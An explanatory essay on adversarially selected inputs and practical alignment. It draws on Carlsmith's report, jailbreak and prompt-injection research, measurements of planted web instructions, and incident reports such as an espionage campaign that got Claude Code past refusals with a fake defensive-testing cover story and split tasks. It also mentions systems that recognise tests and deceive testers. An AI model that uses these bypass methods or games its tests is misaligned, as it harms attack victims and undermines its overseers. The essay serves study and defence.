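# Adversarially selected inputs in an AI system's deployment distribution

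## Alignment judged by the inputs a system receives

An AI system's *deployment distribution* describes how often each possible input occurs while the system is in use. Most of a chatbot's inputs come from people with ordinary requests, such as drafting a letter or converting a recipe. A smaller number come from people who want the system to fail. Some of them are users who try to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Others plant instructions in a web page or email that the system will later read. An input is *adversarially selected* if someone chose it because they expected it to make this system fail.

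AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, and adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) combined the two and concluded that existing alignment techniques, which did not specifically account for inputs optimised to cause failure, were unlikely to remove the security risks that language models already faced. How far that conclusion counts against a system's alignment depends on what "aligned" means, and in particular on which inputs are used to judge the system.

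### Inputs and misaligned behaviour

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes alignment's dependence on inputs explicit. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to examine the argument that advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity. He defines an *input* as information that a system receives through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt for the language model GPT-3. Rewriting the model's weights, the numbers set by training, does not count. He compares this to a soldier, whose loyalty need not withstand arbitrary kinds of brain surgery. A web page does count if the designers built the system to read web pages, whoever wrote it.

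*Misaligned behaviour* is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with the system's objectives. Suppose a designer wants an AI system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it wrongly predicted a share price. This behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because the system was pursuing the right objective and failed through lack of competence. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, rather than one giving a bad presentation.

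Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to tell whether a failure comes from a system's objectives or from something else, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep. The word "intended" is also imprecise. Designers may have no intention about how a robot should react to an asteroid impact, because they never thought about asteroids, and Carlsmith suggests that "unwanted" may be the better word for such cases. Anyone trying to make a system fail has good reason to look for situations its designers did not consider.

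### Full and practical alignment

Carlsmith calls a system *fully aligned* if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. This includes situations as unlikely as a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning hitting a bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, but not a change in the laws of physics.

The standard concerns only a system's objectives, so a fully aligned system can still make mistakes, fall for a deception, or cause a catastrophe by accident. It also does not need to share all of its designers' values. A house-cleaning robot, for example, does not need to know its owner's politics, and it could meet the standard by shutting down or asking a human whenever it receives an input its designers did not mean it to handle.

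A system is *practically aligned* if it shows no misaligned behaviour, meaning misbehaviour caused by its objectives, on any of the inputs it will in fact receive. It is *fully aligned* if it shows none on any input. Full alignment therefore guarantees practical alignment whatever inputs the system receives, and Carlsmith considers it very desirable for that reason. He calls it at the least a red flag if a system's objectives would lead it to harm you under some physically possible circumstances. But he also writes that practical alignment is what we ultimately care about.

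His example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply both town A and town B, but a problem with its objectives causes it to send electricity only to town A during certain kinds of storms. The system is not fully aligned, but it is practically aligned as long as no such storm occurs.

Carlsmith uses the grid example to distinguish misbehaviour in general from *misaligned power-seeking*, the kind that worries him most. He means active efforts by a system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Leaving town B without electricity may do serious harm, but it is not power-seeking. Hacking into extra computers to work out better ways of supplying town A would be, and so would resisting human efforts to take the grid away from the system. He therefore defines narrower versions of both standards. A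 system is *fully PS-aligned* if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, and *practically PS-aligned* if it does not do so on any input it will in fact receive.

### The premises about inputs

Carlsmith's six-premise argument for existential risk relies on the practical standard. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make and execute plans, and understand what gaining power over humans would let them do. Premise 3 is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways "on any of the inputs they'd encounter if deployed" than to build ones that would, but that are still superficially attractive to deploy. Premise 4 is that some deployed APS systems "will be exposed to inputs" on which they seek power in unintended and very harmful ways, with combined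 damage of, say, more than a trillion dollars.

When Carlsmith restated the premises at the end of the report to assign probabilities, he worded premise 3 in terms of systems that would be "practically PS-aligned if deployed". He put 40% on premise 3 and, assuming the earlier premises hold, 65% on premise 4. The 40% partly reflects how hard he found it to reason about practical PS-alignment. He expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but practical PS-alignment depends on how a system's capabilities, objectives and the circumstances it meets fit together, and circumstances are hard to forecast.

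Restatements of Carlsmith's premises can easily lose the reference to inputs. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents his premises alongside its own restatement, in which some capable systems "will develop goals which are misaligned with human goals" and some of these will then seek power to achieve those goals. The restatement is simpler and sometimes more convenient, but it describes only the systems. In Carlsmith's version, a system with a dangerous disposition does no damage until it receives an input that triggers that disposition, so the argument must also include a claim about which inputs systems will receive.

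### Making objectives safe on some inputs, and keeping the rest out

Carlsmith divides the work of achieving practical PS-alignment into two tasks:

1. Designers must shape the system's objectives so that, on some set of inputs $X$, pursuing them does not lead to misaligned power-seeking.
2. Designers and other decision-makers must keep every input outside $X$ away from the system.

If a system doesn't seek power on any input in $X$ and receives only inputs in $X$, no input that triggers power-seeking ever reaches it. The larger $X$ is, the less anyone has to rely on restricting inputs, and if $X$ contains every physically possible input, no restriction is needed. A small $X$ can also be enough if someone can keep all other inputs out.

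Carlsmith uses an example from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger to illustrate objectives that are safe only on $X$. Developers train a system to find its way out of mazes, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system may learn to find the green arrow instead of the exit. If it does, it will go to the arrow even when the arrow is somewhere else. Here $X$ is the set of mazes with the arrow at the exit. Both objectives lead to the same behaviour on those mazes, so good behaviour on a million of them would not reveal the problem.

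Carlsmith looks mainly to control over a system's circumstances, meaning its options and incentives, to keep inputs inside $X$. A computer without internet access, for example, rules out certain kinds of hacking. People manage one another in the same way. Carlsmith can hire a contractor who cares only about his own money, so long as he pays the contractor for the work and keeps him out of the company bank account. Ideally, Carlsmith adds, deployment inputs would come from the same distribution as training inputs. He thinks this is very difficult to ensure and may be impossible, because the world changes, partly through the system's own actions. Moving from the laboratory to a position of real influence is itself a change, and a sophisticated system might notice it.

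### Who decides what a system will receive

Practical alignment depends on "the inputs it will in fact receive", and so on a system's environment as well as the system itself. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that practical alignment holds relative to a set of inputs. Two copies of the same model can therefore differ in practical alignment because one sorts a warehouse catalogue while the other answers email from the public. The second copy can also suddenly lose its practical alignment, with no change to the model, if somebody discovers an input in $B$ and sends it.

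That possibility makes a system's alignment depend partly on what other people do. A storm arrives regardless of how badly the grid handles it, but someone who knows that the maze system follows green arrows will paint one in the wrong place because the system will follow it. We can then infer very little from the rarity of such mazes in training about how often the system will meet one. Carlsmith gives several reasons why developers will struggle to predict the inputs a system meets after deployment, including a rapidly changing world, poor understanding of how the system works, and capabilities it may gain later. He also expects that people will find more and more uses for useful systems and so expose them to new temptations. These passages describe problems caused by change and ordinary demand, not by people deliberately searching for $B$.

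In the section of Carlsmith's report titled "Adversarial dynamics", the adversary is the AI system, rather than an outside attacker as a reader from computer security might expect. Passing its tests might help a system with problematic objectives achieve them, so it might manipulate the tests or deceive the people who run them. As a rudimentary example, he quotes a description of an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. Ofria measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When he randomised the test inputs, they evolved to hold back their replication only some of the time, which let some of them pass.

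Deceptive systems and outside attackers both make good test results weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. A deceptive system has to tell testing from deployment, but a system under attack doesn't, because the attacker's inputs make deployment different from testing. The system under attack may have behaved sincerely in every test.

Carlsmith's later writing keeps the practical standard. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* he considers "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI has a genuine option to go rogue successfully, and notes that it needs to behave safely only on those it will in fact be exposed to, not on all conceivable ones. His essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the same qualification. The adversary is still the AI, but *Giving AIs safe motivations* also cites jailbreaks as evidence that good behaviour is hard to get even under favourable conditions.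 The models are capable of behaving well, people can tell when they do not, and none of the inputs offers a catastrophic option, yet developers still have a very hard time making models immune to jailbreaks. Carlsmith thinks this difficulty could easily persist.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial robustness

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, an AI homework tutor might refuse to write a pupil's essay until the pupil finds a way of asking that works.

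In *prompt injection*, a third party places instructions in material that a system reads, so that the system acts for that party instead of its user. For example, a user asks an assistant to compare local restaurants, and one owner's web page contains a hidden instruction to recommend his restaurant. If the assistant obeys, the user gets bad advice even though they did nothing unusual.

*Adversarial robustness* is how well a system behaves on inputs chosen to make it fail, under a stated *threat model*. The threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. A spam filter may catch nearly all ordinary junk mail and still have poor adversarial robustness if senders who study it can get their messages through.

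Sources use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. The current edition of the standard taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has separate headings for direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. An earlier edition classified jailbreaking as direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in a blog post also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* separates the terms because a jailbreak works against the limits that training put into the model, while prompt injection exploits the way an application's builders let trusted and untrusted material mix. Pillar Security sells security products, but the distinction is sound, and it matters for Carlsmith's second task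 because keeping hostile users away from a system does not protect it from hostile web pages.

Older work on adversarial robustness concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Lecture notes from an MIT course treat jailbreaks as the language-model counterpart of these *adversarial examples*. A failure counts as a robustness failure if someone deliberately caused it, whatever went wrong inside the system, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws, such as plain inaccuracy, that cause trouble without an attacker. Whether it is also an alignment failure depends on the objectives behind it, whoever chose the input. Some successful attacks may therefore not reveal misalignment, and researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks do.

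The philosopher Milliere (2023) took vulnerability to attack as proof that existing alignment strategies were insufficient. In later work, Milliere called these methods fundamentally shallow because they steer models towards safe responses to specific prompts without giving them any general means of handling adversarial inputs. In Carlsmith's terms, Milliere's claim is that the set of inputs $X$ is small and has an irregular boundary. Carlsmith's standard allows for a small $X$ as long as the system receives no inputs outside it, but strangers can influence the inputs of a system that they can write to or that reads what they have written. How much does good behaviour on inputs from typical users show about a system that will also receive inputs chosen to make it fail? Can such a system be practically aligned without being robust to attack?

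## What makes an input adversarially selected

Both questions depend on telling an adversarially selected input from one that is merely difficult, and the two can look identical. Carlsmith's maze system, which follows green arrows, might fail on a rare input if a printer very occasionally misplaced the arrow, or on a noisy one if a smear on the camera lens looked like an arrow. It might also fail on an input unlike its training data if the company switched to a supplier that marks entrances in green. None of these inputs is adversarially selected, but a maze would be if a rival who had watched the system at work painted an arrow in a dead end.

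How often an adversarially selected input turns up depends on how this particular system responds to it. If the developer repairs the system so that it handles all of these mazes correctly, the printer will still make mistakes, the lens will still get dirty and the supplier will still use green, but the rival will stop painting arrows or look for something else that works.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues made the same distinction for spam filters in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They argued that existing methods for "concept drift", meaning data that change over time, could not solve the spam problem because those methods did not allow the change to depend on the classifier itself.

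An attacker who finds a failure in a system returns to it, while ordinary users usually avoid the failures they find. For example, someone who finds that a chatbot is bad at arithmetic stops asking it to do sums.

An adversarially selected input doesn't have to be strange. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that what matters about an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it. The paper objects to a large literature on tiny, often invisible changes to images. If a classifier gets some ordinary pictures wrong, an attacker can submit ordinary pictures until one works, which the paper calls the "test set attack". Its example is Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog. People on Twitter had fooled it, apparently without machine learning expertise, and one of the photos showed a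 dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

### Hard cases

If a curious user types an odd question into a chatbot and gets an answer the developer never wanted, the input was not adversarially selected, because the user did not expect the failure. Sending the same words the next day to get the same answer would be adversarial selection. A developer who has only the logs may be unable to tell the two inputs apart. Someone who types odd things in the hope that something will break is an intermediate case, but it makes sense to count him as an attacker because, like the person submitting photos to Not Hotdog, he picks inputs for their chance of causing a failure.

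A jailbreak copied from a forum is adversarially selected because the person who copied it chose it expecting it to work on this system. Copying takes no skill, but the jailbreak still counts, even if its author wrote it for another model or the developer has already blocked it. Copied jailbreaks probably lag behind changes to the system, since people keep trying an old one until they hear that it has stopped working.

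A web page that someone has planted for any AI agent that reads it is a less clear case. (An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as opening pages or sending email.) The page's author may never have heard of the agent that ends up reading it. The page is best read as selected against a class of systems, with a frequency that depends on how the class behaves. If one small developer makes its agent immune, the author has no reason to take the page down, and the agent will keep encountering it. For that developer, planted pages are much like storms, because their frequency doesn't depend on how its agent behaves. But if the most popular agents become immune, the author must change the page or give up.

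Planted pages also make hostile conversations harder to count. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats an agent's work as a series of messages exchanged with a user, tools and outside parties, and an attacker may control any of these. A single tool result can therefore make a conversation count as hostile, whoever the user is.

### Harmless requests that add up to harm

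Some attackers never send an input that makes the system fail. *LLM Censorship* (2023) pointed out that people can assemble a forbidden output from permitted ones, and concluded that developers should treat the control of model outputs as a security problem. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed this working with several models. The attacker has a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that mostly doesn't, and gives the capable model the hard but harmless parts of a task and the weaker model the easy but harmful parts. On tasks that asked for code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time in combination, and neither got much above 3% alone. A language model wrote the tasks and another judged the results, so the exact rates are rough, but the gap is very large.

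Jones and colleagues stress that the attacker does not get round the capable model's safety mechanisms, and that even a perfectly aligned model could enable harm in this way. The attacker picks each request because he expects the model to answer it well, so no single request is adversarially selected. Whether the set of requests is adversarially selected depends on what counts as one input. If an input is everything that a user sends, a developer could fairly say that the system failed on it. But if the attacker spreads the requests over several companies' models, no developer receives the whole set. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers must keep reassessing a model while it is in use, since each new model that others release creates new combinations.

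Later work found the same weakness in single agents. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave seven agents 253 harmful office and computing tasks, first whole and then in parts, and cleared the conversation history between parts. Six of the seven, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks came in parts, the same six refused only 5.5% to 16.6% and completed 42.7% to 68.3%.

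Developers can look for such attacks in a user's history. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. The paper reports tests of detectors on single prompts and on users' histories, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect detection. The better detector scored 0.71 on single prompts and 0.86 on histories. An attacker who anticipated the defence could still greatly increase its false alarms, and the method assumes that the company can link all the requests to one person.

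Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitoring set-ups, and their best monitors separated harmful split-up tasks from harmless ones well, with a score of 0.95. But all of them were poor at raising the alarm in time to be useful, after the agent's first harmful step and before the attacker's goal was complete.

### A model of mixed traffic

Let $s$ be the system, $P$ the distribution of typical inputs, $A(s)$ the distribution of inputs that attackers choose given $s$, and $e$ the attackers' share of the traffic. The deployment distribution is then

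$$D(s) = (1-e)\,P + e\,A(s).$$

If $s$ fails on a fraction $p$ of typical inputs and a fraction $a$ of the attackers' inputs, its overall failure rate is $(1-e)p + ea$. A failure is any behaviour the developer did not want, whether it comes from the system's objectives or from incompetence.

Take a chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day, with these illustrative figures:

- It fails in one typical conversation in a million, so $p = 0.000001$.
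- One conversation in ten thousand comes from an attacker, so $e = 0.0001$.
- Attacks succeed 20% of the time, so $a = 0.2$.

The 9,999,000 typical conversations produce about 10 failures a day, and the 1,000 hostile ones produce 200. Attackers therefore account for 0.01% of the traffic and 95% of the failures. If the developer made the chatbot ten times more reliable for typical users, the daily total would fall only from 210 to 201. Even with only 50 conversations a day, attackers would cause as many failures as everybody else.

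The same arithmetic can help a developer choose between systems. Suppose a defence cuts the attackers' success rate from 20% to 5% but makes the chatbot less reliable for typical users. It prevents 150 failures a day, so it is worth having unless ordinary failures rise from 10 a day to 160 or more. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison of image classifiers, in which one defended classifier made fewer errors than an undefended one only if attackers of the type it was built for were present at least 7.1% of the time. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, added that in most cases it is too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are.

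The model holds $P$ fixed, although typical users also change their habits. It counts all failures equally, but attackers choose which failure to cause, so elicited failures will often be worse. It also measures success per conversation, so an attacker who can try again will succeed more than 20% of the time. Innocent-looking requests that add up to harm appear in the logs as typical traffic that the system handled correctly, so a developer who estimates $e$ and $a$ from single conversations will miss them.

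### What happens after a patch

The developer of this chatbot finds the attack most people are using and blocks it. The next day the same people try it again, and it works 1% of the time. Some give up, and the others find a new method that works as well as the old one did. Later the developer connects the chatbot to its users' email accounts, which makes it much more rewarding to attack.

| Stage | Hostile conversations a day | Attack success | Elicited failures | Ordinary failures | Total |
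|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| The day after | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| After attackers find a new method | 500 | 20% | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| After the developer adds email access | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

The typical users did not change at any stage. A developer who measured failures the day after the patch would correctly report a tenfold improvement for that day. Replaying old conversations through the patched system would also show the improvement, because it tests the new system, $s'$, on the traffic that the old system attracted, $D(s)$. The developer needs to know how $s'$ handles $D(s')$, and no log of $D(s')$ exists until people have had time to attack $s'$.

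*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general theory of models that change the data they later receive, with the data distribution written as a function of the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. People other than attackers can also cause such changes. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of bank customers who alter their finances to get a better score from an automated credit model. *Performative Prediction* calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the distribution that its own deployment produces, so retraining on the new data would return the same model. Repeated patching can be understood as a search for a stable model, but attackers may keep changing which model is stable.

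### The defender commits and the attacker responds

Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between two players. The designer trains a filter on innocent and malicious messages and puts it into use. The spammer then alters his messages to get them past the filter, but only if he gains more than he loses by doing so. He cannot alter innocent messages. The designer responds with a new filter that takes the spammer's alterations into account.

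One test used 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages before any were altered. The simulated spammer could then add words to his messages. He lost one unit for each added word and gained 20 for each message that got through, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. The standard filter then missed all 481 spam messages, while a filter that anticipated the spammer's best move missed 93 and flagged no genuine messages. When the spammer could swap words for synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 messages and the improved one missed 164.

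The improved filter had a large advantage because the experiment gave it the spammer's exact costs and gains. The spammer also had complete knowledge of the original filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier an unrealistic assumption, and studied instead how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it. They found efficient ways to do so for simple linear filters. Chatbot users are in a similar position, since they can learn about the model from its answers without seeing inside it.

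When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for many rounds, it never settled. The spammer added words that the filter associated with genuine mail. Retraining on those messages removed the association, so the spammer dropped the words. The next round of retraining restored it, and the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. This shows that retraining on the latest attacks need not produce a stable filter, although the simulation had only one spammer with a fixed strategy, and other such contests might settle.

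The order in which the attacker and defender move matters a great deal. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attack method that ignores the defender's model defines a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train a better model on them. Jailbreaks copied from forums are roughly like this. If the method depends on the defender's model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. Papers proposing ways to detect adversarial images often left the order of moves unclear, and Gilmer and colleagues think more clarity might have prevented some of the repeated cycles in which one paper proposed a defence and the next broke it.

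### What an attacker is free to change

$A(s)$ contains only inputs that an attacker can produce and still get what he wants from. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no person could detect | They found no convincing real case |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirate streams a boxing match and alters the picture to escape a copyright detector |
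| Anything that a person would take for a real input | A recording sounds harmless to people nearby but triggers a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries the necessary content | A spam email must still advertise the product |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The list was written for classifiers, but it carries over to language models fairly well. A user attempting a jailbreak can phrase the request in any way that still gets a useful answer. Someone who plants instructions in a shared document has to make them look unsuspicious if colleagues will read the document, but can write anything if only an agent will. The same agent can therefore face quite different attacks in two companies, depending on whether people look at what it reads.

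### Why attackers respond to value and robustness

Neither $e$ nor $A(s)$ stays fixed, because the spammer attacks only when the gain exceeds the cost. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, a gain of 20 units justified adding up to 20 words, and a gain of 40 would have justified up to 40. More valuable targets attract more attackers and justify more effort from each. A maze solver run as a hobby has very few attackers, but the same model guiding delivery robots would have more.

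An attacker's gain also depends on what he could get elsewhere. Brown and colleagues measure "misuse uplift", which is how much more an attacker succeeds with a strong model that has safeguards than with a weak model that refuses nothing. If a free model would answer the question just as well, there is little reason to attack a guarded one. A model far ahead of the unrestricted alternatives is a much more attractive target. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about the altered stop signs researchers have used to fool vision systems. Anyone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes less effort and no knowledge of machine learning.

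Greater robustness makes attacks harder. Some attackers give up, which lowers $e$, and others change their methods, which alters $A(s)$. Brown and colleagues' results suggest how much the best method depends on the target. They measured how often attackers got correct answers to 50 hazardous biology questions. Against OpenAI's o3-mini, the best jailbreak succeeded 86% of the time, and splitting the question into harmless parts succeeded 82% of the time. Against GPT-5, the best jailbreak succeeded 19% of the time and splitting the question succeeded 51% of the time. An attacker who could use both methods would have little reason to prefer either against o3-mini, but a strong reason to split questions against GPT-5.

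A low share of attackers can therefore result from good defences. The 7.1% threshold for the image classifier is based on the assumption that the choice of model does not affect the attackers' share. If a developer sees only one attack in ten thousand conversations and removes a burdensome defence for that reason, attacking the system becomes easier and more rewarding. Attacks may then become more common once people notice.

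## Attackers and planted text in real deployments

Only one in ten thousand of the imaginary chatbot's conversations was hostile, but those conversations caused 95% of its failures. No comparable figure seems to be public for a real chatbot. The available measurements are partial, and include collections of chat logs, developers' counts of banned accounts and scans of the web for planted instructions. They clearly show that attackers are present, but each measures something slightly different from attackers' share of traffic.

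### Jailbreaks in chat logs

*WildChat* (2024) collected about a million ChatGPT conversations and searched them for jailbreak prompts already circulating online. One prompt appeared 408 times, or in about one conversation in 2,500 if each use was in a separate conversation. This search misses jailbreaks that users wrote themselves, so the true share of jailbreak attempts in these logs must have been higher.

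The researchers also ran two automatic toxicity classifiers over the users' messages. One flagged 8.12% of the messages and the other 6.05%. Both flagged the same 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%. These figures don't estimate the share of attackers. One classifier put 88.51% of the messages it flagged in the sexual category, and somebody who asks for an erotic story may not know that the model will refuse. A careful attacker may also write nothing that a toxicity classifier would flag.

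Jailbreak prompts are hard to recognise by their subject matter too. *Do Anything Now* (2023) compared jailbreaks that people had shared online with ordinary prompts. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts. But most were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask the model to play a character in a game or story, so a filter for such requests would catch many innocent users.

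The jailbreaks people favor also change quickly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracked votes through 2023 on Jailbreak Chat, a website where people posted and rated jailbreaks, and used them to simulate which prompts people would pick on a given day. Simulated novices chose prompts in proportion to total score, and simulated experts chose those whose scores were rising fastest. Because the traffic was simulated, the work is evidence of which jailbreaks were popular, not of how many people tried them.

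All of these studies cover chatbots from 2023 and early 2024. Developers have since changed their models a great deal, and attackers respond to such changes, so the figures are a poor guide to the current share.

### Banned accounts

More recent figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). In its July 2026 update, Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

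The eightfold rise in bans does not show that attacks rose eightfold. Anthropic bans people for misuse, but also for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from a country it does not serve. The 2025 pages mention only breaches of its usage policy, so the company may have widened what it counts. One person can also open many accounts, and better detection would raise the number even if nobody's behaviour changed. Some of the banned users had done nothing wrong. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans. It does not give the total number of accounts alongside these figures, so we cannot calculate what share of users or conversations they represent.

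Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that their owners were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It chose these accounts, which it described as a subset of its bans, because it had enough detail to study their methods. Hundreds of such users therefore existed on one company's service, but we can't tell from this sample how common they were.

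### Planted instructions on the public web

Prompt injection on web pages is easier to count because anyone can read the pages. The most thorough count so far is by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. This sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) and contained 27,860 matches. Two reviewers removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed the subject, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

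That comes to about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Few of these cases fit the popular picture of a stranger hiding text on somebody else's site. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions, and people who post material such as job advertisements had placed 17.6%. Only 1.8% were in visitors' comments and other contributions.

To learn more about the instructions' aims, the researchers added pages from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 instructions. One instruction could have several aims, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

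| Aim of the planted text | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the system reading the page, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 |
| Prevent the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Get a visiting AI to reveal itself | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or the system's private instructions | 13 |

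Most of this text comes from a conflict between site owners and the companies that scrape their pages. An owner who tries to fill a scraper's output with junk is plainly choosing an input to make it fail. A notice that forbids using a page for training is a less clear case, because the system's designers may want the system to respect it. Attempts to steal information, which would worry an ordinary user most, made up fewer than one in a thousand of the instructions.

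The planted text also tended to stay in place. The researchers found year-old archived copies of most of the pages, and 65.8% of those copies already contained an injection. 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the instructions. Both findings are what we would expect if most authors paste in a familiar text and leave it there without checking which agents obey it. For the developer of any one agent, such pages are more like storms than like an opponent who watches and adapts.

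In a laboratory test, some small models obeyed the planted text in up to 8% of trials, so it is not harmless. The count is also a lower bound, because searching for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages, and Common Crawl contains few pages that require a login. A site could also show planted text only to AI agents and an innocent page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

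Google scanned several monthly editions of the same archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the results and had people check what remained. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, messages meant to keep AI agents away and advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but these attempts looked crude. Google saw no significant number of the advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025.

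The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the number of pages behind this percentage, so the absolute increase could be small. Google and Khodayari's team also relied on the same archive, so both studies have the same gaps. The largest is social media, which Google has left for a separate study.

Other reports support this but don't add a measured rate. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes separate findings by the security company Forcepoint. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents.

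### An espionage campaign with a cover story

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a well-known case of a determined attacker using a deployed AI system. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

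Claude's training should have led it to refuse this work. The attackers got around the training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be running defensive tests. They also built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The cover story is a jailbreak, but the separate tasks are closer to individually harmless requests that together cause harm.

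Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In another, it copied and sorted stolen data for several hours before a person approved what to take. Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the group had to check its results.

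Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. It banned the accounts over the next ten days and informed the victims and the authorities. Anthropic is the only source for this description, since nobody outside the company can examine the conversations. Its report is strong evidence that the attackers supplied these inputs and that Claude carried out the tasks, because the company's logs would record both. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic identified the group correctly.

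Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same methods as this campaign. One Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic linked to state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rewrote the malware when they had. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and warned that they "aren't typical misuse", so their number cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks occur.

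### An instruction in a bug report

Cline makes a coding assistant that developers install on their own computers. In December 2025 it set up a Claude-based AI agent to handle new "issues" on GitHub, where it publishes its code. Issues are public messages, typically bug reports, that anyone with a free account can write. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a configuration mistake gave the agent far more permissions than this job needed. As a result, text in an issue's title could lead the agent to run commands that put Cline's software releases at risk.

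Khan (2026) made the flaw public on 9 February in *Clinejection*, after failing to get a response from the company. He wrote that any attacker with a GitHub account could have exploited it since 21 December. The AI Incident Database includes his later statement that he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's project. A real attack followed the disclosure.

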